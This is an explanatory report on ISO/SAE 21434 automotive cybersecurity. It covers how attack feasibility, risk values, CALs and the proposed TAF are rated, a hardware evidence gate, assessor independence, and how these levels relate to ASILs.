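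Suppose nobody has found a way into the imaginary car's cellular unit. The team estimates that an expert (6 points) would need up to six months (17) and a restricted specification (3). The attacker can try at any hour and from any distance, so the window of opportunity is unlimited (0), and an ordinary computer is enough (0). The sum is 6 + 17 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 26, so the attack feasibility is very low.

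The rating is sensitive to how the scale scores time. An attack scores 4 points if it takes up to a month and 17 if it takes up to six months, so going from three weeks to five adds more points than going from a layman to a team of experts. The scale that Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce from EVITA gives only 10 points for up to six months. With 10 points for time instead of 17, the attack on the brakes would score 19 and its feasibility would be medium, two ratings higher.

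### Two shorter methods

The vector-based method rates feasibility only by the access an attack needs. A network attack, which can come from anywhere, rates high. An adjacent attack, which comes from nearby, such as within Bluetooth range, rates medium. A local attack rates low, and a physical attack, for which the attacker must touch the equipment, rates very low. The method suits early design, when the team knows that the cellular unit will have a cellular connection but not what software it will run.

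The third method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the IT industry uses to score software flaws. It calculates an exploitability score:

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

Here $V$ is the attack vector (0.85 for network, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.55 for local and 0.20 for physical) and $C$ is the attack complexity (0.77 if low, 0.44 if high). $P$ is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and ranges from 0.85 for none to 0.27 for high. $U$ is 0.85 if the attack requires no user action and 0.62 if it does. A score of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility.

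For the attack on the brakes, with high complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, the score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.2. This is well above the limit for very low feasibility, which is how the points method rated the same path. The vector-based method rates it high. The choice of method can therefore change the rating a lot even when everyone agrees on the facts.

*In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, cites a 2021 comparison in which Powley and colleagues found that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. The paper's own example, an electric window, shows how much the results can differ. An attacker wants to disable the sensor that stops the window from closing on somebody's hand, either through the car's network connection or by plugging into the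 diagnostic connector. Using a simplified scale of one to four points per factor, Costantino and colleagues rated the attack's feasibility as medium through the diagnostic connector and low through the network connection.

Their levels translate into 16 or 17 points on the Annex G scale for the diagnostic connector, which is medium feasibility, and 31 for the network connection, which is very low. The vector-based method would reverse the order, with very low feasibility for the connector and high feasibility for the network. A manufacturer would therefore deal with the connector first under the points method and the network first under the vector-based method.

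### The risk value and the decision that follows

The team combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, using either a formula or a matrix. Marques and colleagues reproduce the example matrix from the standard.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

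If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the team can use the most feasible one, as the standard does in an example. If a threat could cause several damage scenarios, each gets its own risk value. The forged braking command has severe impact and, by the points method, very low feasibility, so its risk value is 2.

The team then chooses whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid the risk by leaving out the function. If it decides to reduce the risk, it sets cybersecurity goals and then defines controls, as *Risk assessment according to the ISO/SAE 21434:2021* describes. If the company shares the risk, or retains it because of some assumption, it records its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, for example that nobody outside the workshop can reach a certain connector. It can then monitor whether the claim still holds.

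The standard does not define which risk values are acceptable. Costantino and colleagues list this as a limit because two companies can find the same risk in the same kind of part and treat it differently. Breier and Hou say that companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or higher. The standard allows an exemption from most development requirements at the lowest risk value, 1. In the example matrix, a severe impact always gives a higher value, so the exemption never applies to it.

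### How Annex E sets the CAL

In the example in Annex E, the CAL depends on impact and attack vector rather than on the risk value, so the riskiest threats do not necessarily get the highest levels. Some accounts of the standard do not clearly separate the CAL from the risk value. Feasibility affects the CAL only through the attack vector, which is one of the things that make an attack easier or harder.

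Rajaram and Belz printed the full table in January 2021, when the standard was still a draft. Breier and Hou give the same values for the physical column of the published standard.

| Impact | Physical | Local | Adjacent | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | CAL 2 | CAL 3 | CAL 4 | CAL 4 |
| Major | CAL 1 | CAL 2 | CAL 3 | CAL 4 |
| Moderate | CAL 1 | CAL 1 | CAL 2 | CAL 3 |
| Negligible | – | – | – | – |

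The CAL table follows a simple sum, as the ASIL table does. If the impacts are numbered from 1 (moderate) to 3 (severe) and the attack vectors from 1 (physical) to 4 (network), the CAL is the sum of the two numbers minus 2, with results below 1 counted as 1 and results above 4 counted as 4. Each of the four levels appears three times in the table.

The forged braking command has severe impact and arrives over a network, so its goal gets CAL 4. If an attacker could forge it only by connecting a device to the wiring inside the car, the impact would still be severe, but the goal would get CAL 2.

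A CAL determines how rigorous the engineering has to be, so the team needs it at the start of the project and cannot easily change it later. The annex therefore relies on factors that tend to stay the same, such as how deadly a crash at motorway speed would be and whether the unit has a cellular connection. The time, skill and knowledge that an attack needs, by contrast, can all drop within a day.

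Suppose a researcher publishes a working attack on the cellular unit, with instructions. Someone repeating the attack needs up to a week (1 point), proficient skill (3), no secret information (0) and an ordinary computer (0), and has an unlimited window of opportunity (0). The sum falls from 26 to 4, which raises feasibility from very low to high and the risk value from 2 to 5. The CAL stays at 4. If the company had set its level of rigour by the risk value, it would have built the brake controller's defences with little care and discovered the mistake when the cars were already on the road.

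Feasibility can still matter indirectly, because a company writes a cybersecurity goal only when it decides to reduce a risk. If it retains every risk below 3, the forged braking command, with a risk value of 2, might never get a goal to which CAL 4 could be attached. A team that wants a stable CAL has to look at impact and attack vector before it dismisses a threat as hard to carry out.

The attack vector can also be unclear or change. In the headlamp example, the attacker who floods the messages starts by plugging a Bluetooth dongle into the diagnostic connector. If the team treats this as a physical attack, a moderate impact gives CAL 1. But some drivers already have such a dongle in the car, so an attacker nearby could start from Bluetooth, which would make the attack adjacent and give CAL 2. The impact can change too, for instance if a software update lets a warning system apply the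 brakes.

### Keeping the ratings current

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments up to date. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* that the standard is not explicit about how to do this. They propose a process that tracks the analyses of a vehicle and its parts throughout the vehicle's life. When somebody finds a new weakness, the team checks whether any attack path in the analysis already includes it. If so, the team updates the path's feasibility and the risk value. If not, the team has overlooked a threat and needs to add it.

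This is harder when a supplier builds the part. The supplier of a cellular unit knows the unit's weaknesses best, while the car maker knows what an attacker could reach from it. Both have reasons to keep their analyses confidential. Grimm and colleagues know of no common format for exchanging TARAs, and they suggest that the contract between customer and supplier state what the two will share and which method they will use.

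### Do analysts agree on feasibility?

The same paper draws on several years of industry projects and conversations with practitioners at at least seven automotive companies. Most companies use their own version of the TARA, and the paper attributes most of the common problems to inconsistent evaluation or the complexity of the industry.

In *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) report similar difficulty in rating feasibility realistically and consistently during their first months with the standard. According to Breier and Hou, they found that the points method often gave results that did not match reality, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. Greiner and colleagues propose modified scales and more specific examples.

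*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the window of opportunity, using a simulation in place of expert opinion. Kamtam and colleagues say that feasibility ratings usually rest on subjective expert opinion, partly because historical data on attacks is hard to obtain. Breier and Hou also found that the window does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. In the *WOLVES* case study, the model estimates the probability that one attacker reaches one target over Bluetooth on two stretches of British motorway. Such a simulation can show how long two cars stay within radio range, but it is less useful for estimating how long an expert would need to find a flaw in the Bluetooth software. That time matters more in the points method, where elapsed time can add up to 19 points and the window only 10.

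Most of this evidence is testimony from practitioners at a range of companies. Their accounts are consistent, but they do not measure how often two teams disagree. None of this evidence comes from an experiment like the one in which Khastgir and colleagues had three groups rate the same hazards for ASILs.

### Why physical attacks get strange ratings

Some of the inconsistency comes from the methods themselves. Breier and Hou examined how the three methods in Annex G treat attacks on hardware. An attacker can read a chip's memory through a debug port, which engineers use to test the chip during development, measure the chip's power consumption to work out a secret key, or briefly disturb its supply voltage so that it skips a security check. Equipment for disturbing the voltage starts at tens of dollars.

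The vector-based method rates every physical attack very low by definition. The CVSS method has the same result, although its formula hides it. For a physical attack $V$ is 0.20, and the other three numbers multiply to at most 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. The score therefore cannot exceed

$$8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.556 \approx 0.91,$$

which is below the limit of 1.05. An unprotected debug port that exposes a key for the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a chip that specialists have tested against attack. Unless the impact is severe, the risk value is 1. The Annex E example has a similar structure, since physical attacks always get the lowest CAL in their row.

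The points method has no such ceiling, but its result depends heavily on who the attacker is and what others have already published. Breier and Hou rated several attack steps against hardware with no special protection. Three are listed below, each with its total points in brackets.

| Attack step | First person to try it | Follower with a unit of their own | Follower in a workshop | Follower with brief access to someone else's car |
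|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read memory through an open debug port | High (4) | High (3) | High (7) | High (13) |
| Disturb the voltage to skip a security check | Medium (14) | High (8) | High (12) | Medium (18) |
| Use an electromagnetic pulse to skip the check of a software update | Very low (27) | High (11) | Medium (15) | Low (21) |

The electromagnetic attack gets each of the four feasibility ratings on the same chip. If the impact is major, its risk value could be anything from 1 to 4. The first attacker spends months finding the right place and moment for the pulse, but later attackers can read how it was done. Smart card testers account for this by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the two.

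Physical access is also a weaker barrier than it sounds, because the attacker can work on a unit that isn't in the victim's car. In 2016, researchers used ordinary programming tools to read the firmware of control units from one group of car makers and found master keys that many cars shared. They did this once, on their own hardware, and could then clone a driver's remote control in any car park after overhearing a single signal from it.

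Breier and Hou conclude that a feasibility rating for a hardware attack is a claim about how well the hardware resists that attack. A team that rates feasibility as "very low" is claiming strong resistance, even if nobody has verified it.

### A gate for evidence

Their remedy is a rule, which they call a gate, for how much support such a claim needs before a team can rely on it. The gate has three levels. At H0, the team may argue that an attack does not matter, and records the argument and its assumptions. At H1, it needs documents, such as a summary of a supplier's security evaluation that covers the exact function and configuration in use. At H2, it needs test results for hardware and software representative of the production car, in enough detail to review. A description of the protective measures is not enough for H1 or H2, because a measure can exist without working.

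To find the level, the team first checks whether an attacker could get the part, or another unit of the same type, and trigger and use the weakness. If not, the level is H0. Next, the team looks for an easier path that dominates the attack being rated, meaning it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of any of the five factors in the points method. An open debug port dominates a power measurement that would reveal the same key, so the team closes the port first and then reconsiders the power measurement. Some dominating paths can't be removed. An attacker on the car's internal network can always block it by flooding it with messages, so the team can assign H0 to a hardware attack that only causes the same blockage.

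For the remaining paths, the level depends on impact and on how far the effects reach:

| Impact | Harm stays within the attacked unit | Harm spreads to other units, or defeats a check on which other protections depend |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | H0 | H0 |
| Moderate | H0 | H1 |
| Major | H1 | H2 |
| Severe | H1 | H2 |

If somebody has published an attack on the same family of parts, H1 becomes H2. The feasibility rating does not affect the level, because that rating is what is in doubt. Until it has the evidence, the team must rate the attack as if the hardware had no special resistance and the attacker were following published instructions.

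Breier and Hou applied the gate to an imaginary gateway unit and its neighbours, assuming impact ratings of their own.

| Attack | CAL by Annex E | Risk value by the vector-based method | Gate level | Risk value with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fleet-wide diagnostic key through a debug port | 1 | 1 | H2 | 4 |
| Extract a single car's message keys from a security chip | 2 | 2 | H1 | 2 with the supplier's evidence, 5 without |
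| Skip the check of the gateway's software at start-up | 2 | 2 | H2 | 5 |
| Owner removes the speed limit | 1 | 1 | H2 | 4 |
| Tamper with the interior light | 1 | 1 | H0 | Not rated |

Under the vector-based method, a company that reduces only risks of 3 or more would have done nothing about any of these. With the gate, it would have closed the debug port and replaced the shared key with a design that leaves no secret in the gateway. The supplier of the security chip had tested it against power measurement, which supports a rating of very low and a risk value of 2. Without the test summary, the chip would have had a risk value of 5, so suppliers have a strong reason to test and to share the results.

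The gate grades a single step of one attack path, while a CAL grades the work behind a whole cybersecurity goal. A team could therefore use both, for example by setting a goal at CAL 2 and running one hardware test that the gate requires.

Breier and Hou also looked back at ten published attacks on car parts from 2008 to 2025. The vector-based and CVSS methods would rate all ten very low. If each had at least major impact, the gate would have required test results for eight of them and documents for the other two. Because all ten attacks had succeeded, the exercise can show whether the gate misses real dangers but not whether it requires too much testing of parts that would have resisted attack. Breier and Hou chose the attacks themselves and acknowledge the risk of hindsight.

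The gate replaces the most speculative estimates with questions that a team can mostly answer from the design, such as whether cars share a key. It still depends on the impact rating and on a judgement about which attackers to consider. Breier and Hou have not measured whether different analysts would reach the same level. They plan to study this with independent teams and to try the method on a production vehicle.

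## What does a higher CAL make engineers do?

A higher CAL makes engineers carry out the same work more thoroughly. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, points out that conformance with the standard is mandatory at every CAL. A team at the lowest level still has to write cybersecurity requirements, test its controls and check that the vehicle meets its goals. The CAL doesn't determine which controls the team uses, because specific technologies and solutions are outside the standard's scope.

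### From the goal to the component

A CAL belongs to a cybersecurity goal. When engineers break the goal down into requirements, each requirement inherits the goal's CAL. They then allocate the requirements to parts of the car and develop each part to the highest CAL among its requirements. ASILs pass down in much the same way.

In the Annex E example, the imaginary car's goal that nobody can alter braking commands through the cellular connection has CAL 4. The team might derive three requirements from it: the cellular unit must run only software that the manufacturer has signed, the gateway must block braking messages that arrive from the cellular side, and the brake controller must discard any message without a valid cryptographic code. The three requirements and the three components also have CAL 4. If the gateway also protects the seat heating, for which CAL 1 would be enough, the whole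 gateway still needs CAL 4.

A component that many functions share therefore tends to get a high level. This will matter more as the industry moves from many small control units to a few central computers, a shift Breier and Hou describe. One demanding goal could then set the level for software that used to run on a separate control unit.

A goal can also address several threats with different CALs. For example, an attacker could forge a braking command over the cellular network (CAL 4) or through a device wired into the car (CAL 2). Lightman, who co-chairs the group writing a new specification, says in *Overview of PAS 8475* that it clarifies how to assign a CAL when a goal or requirement has more than one.

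### The new specification

ISO/SAE PAS 8475 expands the short annex on CALs into a separate document. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a temporary document that can later contribute to a full standard. This one will contain requirements for determining and using CALs, and an informative annex that introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF). Fourteen countries take part in the project, which ISO began in December 2022.

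The specification is running about a year late. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected publication in October 2025. ISO's final ballot draft has an edition date of July 2026, and Breier and Hou's paper of October 2026 describes the specification as "under publication". The specification's title still names both CAL and TAF, and Breier and Hou define the TAF as the earlier presentations did. The finer details below come from presentations that working group members gave while the text was in draft, so the published version may differ.

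The draft has three levels instead of four: CAL 1 (basic), CAL 2 (intermediate) and CAL 3 (advanced). A bare "CAL 3" in a contract is therefore ambiguous, because it is the second-highest level on the old scale and the highest on the new one. *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (Ghosh and Khader Batcha, 2026) and *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) still use the old scale, with levels from 1 to 4.

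According to Lightman, four factors scale with the level:

- **Activities**: which kinds of work the team does. At a higher level, it might add an attempt by skilled testers to break into the brake controller.
- **Depth**: how far the team takes each activity. It might test ten kinds of malformed message or ten thousand.
- **Formality**: how strictly the team specifies and records the work. An informal review might become an inspection with a checklist and signed results.
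- **Independence**: how far the person who checks the work is from the people who did it.

According to Krzeszewski, the CAL in the draft applies to some requirements of the concept phase, to product development and to validation, which checks that the item achieves its cybersecurity goals. In project management, it affects only the independence of the assessment. It does not apply to the threat analysis, which must come first because its findings determine the CAL. It also does not affect company-wide management, production, maintenance or the continual search for new vulnerabilities. Simon and colleagues describe a wider role for the CAL in the 2021 standard, from concept to decommissioning.

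A higher CAL does not require a company to monitor more closely for new attacks after the sale. The same monitoring requirements apply to the brake controller and the interior light, although the company can choose to monitor the brake controller more closely.

### Credit for isolation

The draft still sets the CAL from impact and attack vector, but a team may also take account of other facts that are unlikely to change, if it justifies them. Krzeszewski lists accessibility, exposure, the operating environment and the degree of separation from other parts. He compares three components:

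| Component | Position in the network | Static risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radio for talking to other vehicles and roadside equipment | Connected to other high-risk units that have direct internet access | Highest |
| Immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key | Behind a secure gateway, but receives data from another network | Reduced |
| Occupant detection | Behind the secure gateway | Lowest |

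A seat sensor may need less scrutiny than a radio that receives signals from outside the vehicle if an attacker can reach the sensor only by defeating the gateway. This reasoning depends on the gateway working, and at this early stage nobody has built it. The gateway should therefore have a CAL that reflects everything it shields. Otherwise, the team has lowered the CAL of several components because of a control that nobody examined closely. As of December 2024, the working group had not yet settled how isolation should affect the CAL.

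### Testing

Wooderson shows the draft's examples for planning integration and verification tests. They divide into breadth, meaning the kinds of test, and depth, meaning the ways of choosing test cases. Some of the tests also appear in ISO 26262, such as checking a part against its requirements and measuring its use of resources. Others are more typical of security work or chip design:

| Kind of test | What it could involve for the brake controller |
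|---|---|
| Fuzz testing | Send huge numbers of malformed messages and watch for crashes |
| Penetration testing | Have skilled people try to break in |
| Static analysis | Examine the code with a tool without running it |
| Dynamic analysis | Observe the program while it runs |
| Mutation testing | Put small errors into the program on purpose and see whether the existing tests catch them |
| Hardware emulation | Run the chip's design on reconfigurable hardware before anyone manufactures it |
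| Hardware formal methods | Prove mathematically that a circuit never reveals a key |

Engineers can derive test cases from the requirements alone, such as a valid braking message and a forged one. They can also divide possible messages into classes that the controller should treat alike, such as messages that are too long and messages that repeat an earlier one, and test at least one from each class. Boundary value analysis adds cases at the limits, such as the highest permitted pressure and the value just above it. In error guessing, an experienced tester tries cases that have gone wrong before, such as a message counter reaching its maximum and restarting at zero.

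ISO 26262 recommends particular tests at each ASIL, but the tables in PAS 8475 only give examples of what to do at each CAL. Krzeszewski says these examples should help people interpret the levels consistently while leaving some flexibility. Two suppliers could therefore both claim CAL 2 after running different tests, and a buyer would have to ask which tests each supplier ran.

### Who checks the work

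An engineer who designed a control is badly placed to notice what is wrong with it, and a manager with a launch date has reasons not to look. ISO 26262 therefore requires greater independence for a functional safety assessment as the ASIL rises. Wooderson sets out its scale in terms of a cybersecurity assessment:

- **I0**: if anyone performs an assessment, it must be someone other than the authors of the work.
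- **I1**: someone other than the authors performs an assessment.
- **I2**: the assessor comes from outside the team that did the work and does not report to the same direct superior.
- **I3**: the assessor is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

I0 and I1 have the same rule about who may do the assessment, but only I1 makes the assessment compulsory. Even I3 does not require an outside firm. An employee in a separate quality department could assess the brake controller, as long as the head of brake development does not control that department's budget and cannot release the product over its objections.

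Wooderson proposes a similar scale for cybersecurity. The table lines up levels with the same rule, but this does not make them equivalent in any other way.

| Assessment | Independence | Functional safety | Cybersecurity (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | – | ASIL A | CAL 1 |
| Recommended | I0 | ASIL B | – |
| Required | I2 | ASIL C | CAL 2 |
| Required | I3 | ASIL D | CAL 3 |

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company decides whether a product needs a cybersecurity assessment, and someone reviews that decision. In the draft's example, the CAL could determine how independent this review must be and what the assessment includes. Wooderson proposes that the CAL also determine how independent the assessors must be.

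The proposed scale has no intermediate level like ASIL B, where an assessment is recommended but not required, so whether a goal needs an assessment depends on the boundary between CAL 1 and CAL 2. Annex E assigns CAL 1 to physical attacks unless the impact is severe. If the proposed scale keeps that rule, many hardware goals would need no assessment, including the one for the debug port with a fleet-wide key, for which Breier and Hou's gate required test results.

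### A separate number for strength

A supplier learns how hard the brake controller must be to attack from the TAF, not the CAL. The TAF is the attack feasibility that should remain once the controls are in place, and the draft defines three values: TAF 1 for medium feasibility, TAF 2 for low and TAF 3 for very low. A team sets a TAF for each threat scenario whose risk it decides to reduce.

The TAF and the impact together determine the remaining risk, so a company that knows how much risk it accepts can work backwards. Suppose it accepts risk values of 1 and 2. With the standard's example matrix, the targets are:

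| Impact | Highest acceptable feasibility | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Medium | TAF 1 |
| Major | Low | TAF 2 |
| Severe | Very low | TAF 3 |

A team could also reduce the impact by having the brake controller limit the pressure that any network message can request. A forged command would then do less damage, and the target could be lower.

In this calculation, the TAF depends on impact alone, while the CAL also depends on the attack vector, so one threat can have a higher TAF but a lower CAL than another. An attacker who forges braking commands by connecting a device to the car's wiring causes severe harm by physical means, which gives TAF 3 but only CAL 2 on the Annex E scale. If somebody blocks the heating app over the internet, the impact might be moderate, which gives TAF 1 but CAL 3. The wiring attack therefore calls for stronger protection and the app for more rigorous development,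 and a single number could not express both rankings.

It seems odd to demand very strong protection for the brakes but little proof that it works. Breier and Hou would use their gate here to decide whether the team can rely on documents or has to run tests, while the TAF would set how much resistance a hardware path needs.

Lightman gives an example of a TAF in a contract. A customer buys component A from a supplier for an item it is developing, in which a secure gateway protects the component. The customer gives the supplier TAF 1 for the component's communication pathway, so the supplier's measures must reduce the feasibility of the attack path to medium. The customer does not share the item's architecture, and the supplier can choose its own controls.

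If component A were the imaginary brake controller and both companies used the points method from Annex G, TAF 1 would mean that an attack needs at least 14 points of effort. TAF 3 would mean at least 25 points, as when an attack takes an expert (6 points) more than six months (19 points).

The contract has to name the rating method, because the target may be meaningless under another. Under the vector-based method, which considers only the access an attack needs, no control in the brake controller could bring a network attack down to TAF 1, while an open debug port would meet TAF 3 without any protection. The contract should also specify when the target applies. Controls that reach TAF 3 on delivery may fall short five years later if somebody has published instructions for the attack.

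The supplier also has to trust the customer's assumptions. It has not seen the architecture, so it cannot check whether the gateway provides the protection that made TAF 1 seem sufficient. Customers like this arrangement partly because it keeps the architecture secret, so the weakness is hard to remove.

### One definition for cars and chips

The main difficulty for PAS 8475 is that ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the whole supply chain, from the company that designs a circuit block to the one that sells the car. Wooderson says this makes it hard to standardise a single definition of how the CAL scales the work. Mathematical proofs about a circuit are useful to a chip designer, but nobody can apply them to a whole vehicle. Measuring memory and processor time suits software but may make no sense for hardware. Several methods for choosing test cases were also devised for software.

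A second gap is that, as of December 2024, the draft did not cover how to use CALs for off-the-shelf components or for parts developed out of context, before they have a buyer. The TAF can apply to out-of-context parts, but a chip maker still has to guess which CAL its future customers will need. A wrong guess is expensive because rigour is hard to add to finished work.

Wooderson proposes a set of CAL profiles, each giving more specific examples of breadth and depth for one tier of the supply chain. His tiers are the whole item, the control unit, software, hardware and semiconductor designs. A CAL 2 requirement on the brake controller could pass to the chip inside it and remain CAL 2, but the chip maker would look up what that means in the hardware profile. Companies in each tier could agree on their own profile.

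A profile written by chip makers should reduce arguments between them about what CAL 2 involves. It might not help the brake company that buys the chip, since the chip makers would have an interest in making CAL 2 cheap to meet. Buyers would need some say in their suppliers' profile.

The profiles are still a proposal. A panel at GlobalPlatform, an industry association that publishes specifications for secure chips and devices, was due to discuss the main obstacles to CAL and TAF ratings and whether component profiles would be a practical way forward. Wooderson and Lightman were on the panel.

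### Evaluation by an outside laboratory

Other industries get assurance from independent laboratories. The best-known scheme is the Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, which manufacturers use for smart cards, smart meters and the digital tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. Its evaluation assurance levels run from EAL 1, which is based on functional testing, to EAL 7, which requires a formally verified design.

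An EAL is more precise than a CAL because it names a fixed package of requirements. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026) contains the individual assurance components in Part 3 and the packages in Part 5. A plus sign, as in EAL 4+, means that the evaluation included components beyond the package. But an EAL applies only to the claims in the product's security target, which describes what the product protects and against whom, so two products at EAL 4 may have been through similar scrutiny of very different claims.

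SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is GlobalPlatform's methodology for connected devices. Laboratories already use it to evaluate secure microcontrollers and external memories. Wooderson suggests linking each CAL profile to a SESIP profile for the same tier, so that a brake company could combine its own engineering evidence with the chip's evaluation. His diagram shows SESIP profiles for microcontrollers, processors and secure memories, and question marks elsewhere. GlobalPlatform says it now has a profile for automotive control units too. Its possible next steps include a CAL rating alongside the SESIP rating and an attack tree aligned with the TAF.

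Wooderson lists the usual complaints that such evaluations are slow and expensive, are hard to extend to the variety of parts in a car, and require companies to control the disclosure of their designs. However, accredited laboratories produce results that buyers can compare, countries can recognise one another's certificates, and several customers can share the cost of evaluating one chip.

*The New Era for Automotive Cybersecurity* proposes mapping SAE J3101, a standard on hardware security for vehicles, to GlobalPlatform's specifications as a route to SESIP certification. It expects manufacturers to reuse certificates across vehicles and authorities to reject fewer laboratory reports during type approval. It also promises "guaranteed security assurance levels", but a certificate can guarantee only that a laboratory did the specified work, not that it found every flaw.

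The EU Cybersecurity Act provides for certification schemes with three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. According to *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025), the levels depend on the probability and impact of an incident, and the basic level requires at least a review of the technical documentation. The paper criticizes the law for not stating which assets are at stake, which leaves it unclear what the impact is on. The CAL avoids this problem because each cybersecurity goal comes from a damage scenario, and it avoids most of the difficulty of estimating probability by considering only the attack vector.

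### Does more rigour buy more security?

It ought to, since tests and reviews find flaws and engineers can fix what they find. But an attacker needs only one flaw, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks until the work is very thorough. Suppose a component starts with $n$ exploitable flaws and each escapes the team's checks independently with probability $q$. The chance that at least one reaches the road is

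$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With ten flaws, the chance that at least one escapes testing is 89% if each has a 20% chance of escaping, 40% if each has a 5% chance, and about 10% if each has a 1% chance. These figures assume that flaws escape independently, which is not true in practice. Tests that never involve physical tampering will miss every flaw that only tampering would expose, no matter how many tests the team runs.

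Published experiments on hardware protections show why the kind of evidence matters. Breier and Hou cite a test of a cipher that used a single parity bit to detect corrupted data. The parity bit did not protect against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. More elaborate codes, which in theory should have detected more errors, did little better than simple ones. In another case, a program shuffled its operations to protect a neural network from attackers who measure power consumption, but it leaked information while generating the shuffled order. Someone reviewing the design documents could easily have approved each of these protections. Measurement revealed the problems, which supports the idea that the right kind of extra work improves security.

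A high level awarded for reasons other than security is much weaker evidence of security. Researchers showed in 2017 that microcontrollers certified to ASIL D, with two processor cores that check each other, were susceptible to deliberately induced faults. Simon and colleagues say that a higher EAL gives greater assurance through structured evaluation but does not inherently guarantee higher security.

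Simon and colleagues also describe ISO/SAE 21434 as widely adopted but CAL certification as less used. They list 20 operating systems and related platforms for vehicles with their formal certification levels. Sixteen have an ASIL, six have an EAL and five have a CAL. Two of the five with a CAL are versions of NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, which have it through BlackBerry's QNX. The other three are Green Hills' INTEGRITY, at CAL 4, and two QNX products, at CAL 2. VxWorks has an EAL of 6+ and no CAL.

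Ghosh and Khader Batcha report a case study in which CALs helped to prioritise work and allocate resources. It concerns how a company distributes its effort, not whether that effort prevented attacks. The paper also includes cases for determining the correct CAL from test results, which is hard to reconcile with fixing the CAL before the work it governs. Krzeszewski says any later change to the CAL should go through formal change management.

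Counts of the vulnerabilities that people report in products at each CAL are hard to interpret. Simon and colleagues note that no reliable mechanism tracks which patches a system has installed, so a scanner may report a flaw that the owner has already fixed. Different authorities also give the same flaw different severity scores, and earlier research found that these scores only weakly predict which flaws attackers exploit.

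CALs are also hard to compare because the level is higher where the danger is greater. A cellular unit at the highest CAL is exposed to the whole internet and attracts researchers, while a seat sensor at CAL 1 attracts hardly any. The cellular unit would probably have more reported flaws even if the extra rigour had removed most of its flaws. A fair comparison would need components with the same attack vector and similar amounts of code, developed to different CALs. Since the attack vector largely determines the CAL, such components will be rare unless some companies do more than their level requires.

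## Can a cybersecurity level be derived from an ASIL?

A manufacturer generally has to rate a cybersecurity goal separately rather than take its CAL from the ASIL of the matching safety goal, although it can reuse part of the rating behind the ASIL. A buyer generally cannot treat a chip developed to ASIL D as secure enough for a high CAL without a separate assessment.

### Why a link looks natural

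Both analyses rate the same injuries. If the imaginary car brakes hard on a motorway, the people in it and behind it are hurt just as badly whether the cause is a flipped memory cell or a forged command. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore takes its safety impact ratings from the severity classes of ISO 26262, as LDRA's *ISO SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity* explains. S3 becomes severe, S2 major, S1 moderate and S0 negligible. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* identifies the seriousness of the outcome as the parameter that connects the two disciplines.

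The scales also resemble each other. According to itemis, a software company, the idea of a graded level in cybersecurity clearly comes from the ASIL. The task force that wrote SAE J3061, the guidebook that preceded ISO/SAE 21434, was assigned to make it consistent with the risk method of ISO 26262, as Mobility Engineering's *SAE Committee Busy Developing Standards to Confront the Cybersecurity Threat* reported. The published scales each have four levels, so A could be paired with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4. This pairing would not work with the draft of PAS 8475, which has three levels.

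Costantino and colleagues mapped the connections between ISO/SAE 21434 and other vehicle standards and found a strong correlation with ISO 26262. This supports coordinating cybersecurity and safety work, but it does not show that CALs and ASILs mean the same thing. While ISO/SAE 21434 was still a draft, Semiconductor Engineering's *Cybersecurity risks in automotive electronics* noted that CALs strongly resemble ASILs and reported that the committee was still debating CALs.

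Suppliers have a commercial reason to want a link between the two scales. A brake controller maker already has staff, templates and audits organised around ASILs, and a second scale means more of all three. Rosenstatter and Olovsson, in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements* (2018), argue that a framework with strict requirements for each security level would simplify specifications and communication between manufacturers and suppliers. They also expect the industry to adopt it much faster if it resembles ISO 26262, because engineers know those processes. However, they doubt that following ISO 26262 closely would suit security, because safety and security differ so much.

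The most persuasive argument for a link is consistency. The manufacturer develops the brake controller to ASIL D because unintended braking can kill. It would be odd to spend years ruling out programming errors that cause braking and then only lightly review the software that keeps out forged braking commands. On this view, any attack that could violate an ASIL D safety goal calls for the most rigorous cybersecurity work.

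### Weaker links

A company could accept part of this reasoning without adopting a conversion table by requiring a threat analysis for any function with an ASIL. SAE supported this approach. According to PlaxidityX's *SAE J3061 Cyber Security Guidebook For Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems*, it recommended J3061 for every function with an ASIL, and for functions associated with propulsion, braking, steering, security or safety. *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) reports that J3061 treats every safety-critical system as cybersecurity-critical, but not the reverse.

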